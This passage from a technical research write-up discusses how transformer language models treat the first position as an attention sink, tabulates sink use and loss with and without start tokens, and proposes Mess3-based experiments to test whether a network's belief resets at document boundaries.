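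The models disagreed most in the first 100 characters. One possible cause is that training gives most weight to long contexts, as Scheibner and colleagues point out. Another is that the models learned different conventions for text with nothing before it. For example, Llama models put a start token before every sequence and Qwen models don't, according to Peng and colleagues.

Even an exact curve for whole documents would not show why the loss falls. In the web-page data, tokens with longer contexts also come later in their documents. The loss could fall because the model has learned more about the document, or because later parts of documents are easier to predict, for instance if many documents end with standard notices. One could separate these explanations by measuring the loss on the same tokens twice, once with the full text before them and once with only the last few hundred characters.

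### The other job of the first position

If real models represent an initial belief, the obvious place to look for it is the activation at the start token. But in large models, that position also serves as an attention sink. An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head, and many heads then put most of their weight on the first position.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the start token receives almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model on a typical prompt. They argue that such attention sinks keep information from mixing too much between positions. For example, one attention head in Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token, which contributes very little to its output, so the head is effectively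 switched off most of the time.

Barbero and colleagues also trained models with 120 million parameters on different kinds of windows, then tested them with and without a start token. In the table, an attention head counts as using the sink if it gives the first position at least 30% of its attention on average.

| Start token in training | Document mask | Test input | Heads using the sink | Loss per token |
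|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Text alone | 65% | 2.70 |
| First in every window | No | Start token, then text | 91% | 2.69 |
| First in every window | No | Text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Before every document | Yes | Start token, then text | 83% | 2.67 |
| Before every document | Yes | Text alone | 50% | 2.68 |
| First in every window | Yes | Start token, then text | 91% | 2.67 |
| First in every window | Yes | Text alone | 0% | 7.78 |

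When the start token came first in every training window, removing it nearly tripled the loss. The network must have relied on the token to keep its attention working, because a wrong initial belief would add far less loss. An ideal predictor that gave the true starting state a weight of one in a million would lose at most 14 extra nats over a whole sequence. The test sequences had at least 512 tokens, so removing the token added roughly 2,500 nats or more per sequence (assuming the losses are in nats, as is usual). This start token marked the beginning of a window cut from joined documents, so the right belief at that point is usually the one for a random position in the stream, not η0.

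Peng and colleagues traced how the sink forms. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output isn't a mixture of different tokens. Later parts of the network detect this and turn the activation into a very large vector with nearly the same direction for every text. In Llama models this happens within two layers, even without a start token. In that case, the first word of the text occupies the first position, and its activation contains relatively little information about which word it is.

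The two functions may also compete during training. Peng and colleagues found that models trained better overall when they removed the loss on the prediction made at the start token. This lets that position act purely as a sink. A model trained this way is not directly trained to predict the first word of a document, so there is less reason to expect η0 at the start token.

*BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, cites recent work arguing that the attention sink holds structured, global information that influences the output. But a start token that comes before everything else can't receive information from the rest of the input, so its activation is the same for every text and can hold only what the model learned in training. The initial belief η0 is also the same for every text, so we can't tell from a constant activation whether it represents η0, serves as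 a sink or does both.

A linear map fitted only at the start token could also be misleading, because it's easy to find a map that connects one activation to one target belief. It is better to fit the map at other positions and then apply it to the start token, although that token's activation may be outside the range where the map works because of its unusual size.

A regression can also predict the initial belief η0 correctly without finding any useful information in the activations. Such a regression predicts the average belief, which equals η0 at every position in a source with a stationary start, because averaging over all possible tokens undoes the updates. In the shuffled control for Mess3, for example, every activation ended up at the centre of the triangle, which is also the initial belief. A convincing test needs a source in which η0 is far from the average belief.

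Testing the network's predictions avoids some of these problems. Given the start token, the network outputs probabilities for the first token, then for the second given the first, and so on. Their product is the network's probability that a document begins with a sequence w, which we can compare with the true probability, η0 T(w) **1**. This shows whether the network predicts as if it started from the right initial belief, wherever it stores that information.

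### A test with several documents in one window

In the studies by Shai, Riechers and Ray and their colleagues, each sequence comes from a single draw from a source, so the input never crosses from one document to another. A limited search found no published experiment that tests whether a network's belief resets at a boundary. The closest design is in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025), which puts several independent sequences from an HMM in one input, separated by delimiters, so that the network can learn from the earlier sequences how to predict the last one. If the network has to infer which HMM produced the sequences, the delimiter should reset its belief about the hidden state but not what it has learned about the HMM.

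A direct test could use the two Mess3 sources. Suppose documents come from either source with equal probability, average 20 tokens from the first and 180 from the second, and always begin in state 1 of their source. The correct belief after each #, η0, is then half on state 1 of the first source and half on state 1 of the second. The average belief over the whole stream puts about 10% of the weight on the first source and 90% on the second, with some weight on all six states. A regression that found no signal would predict this average, which is far from η0.

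The network should read windows containing several documents, with # at each boundary and no document mask. A mask would hide the earlier documents, which the network needs to see, and would also make each # resemble the first position. Peng and colleagues cite a finding that any token becomes an attention sink if it can't attend to the tokens before it.

After training, one would fit the linear map on ordinary tokens and apply it to the activations at each # except the first in the window. If the network resets, the recovered belief should be close to η0 whatever the previous document was. The activations may still contain traces of that document in directions the map ignores, which doesn't matter if the traces don't affect the forecasts. To check whether they do, one could replace the earlier document with another and see whether the forecasts after # change, which they wouldn't for an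 ideal predictor. The average loss on each token after a # should also match the single-document h(ℓ) curve, with ℓ counted from that #.

A second network could serve as a control. Its training stream would have the same sources, but each document would come from the same source as the previous one with probability 0.9. If the reader gives the first source weight p at the end of a document, its weight after the # should be 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Unlike the first network, this one should carry information across the boundary. If both networks behaved as expected, we could rule out that # simply blocks earlier text in every transformer.

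Zhao and colleagues found that document masks lowered the loss even when end tokens were visible, which gives some reason to expect an imperfect reset in larger models. If a small network also failed to reset properly after long training on marked, independent documents, this would show that transformers trained in this way don't follow the ideal predictor across restarts, even though they follow it closely within a single document. The mathematics of the ideal predictor would still hold.
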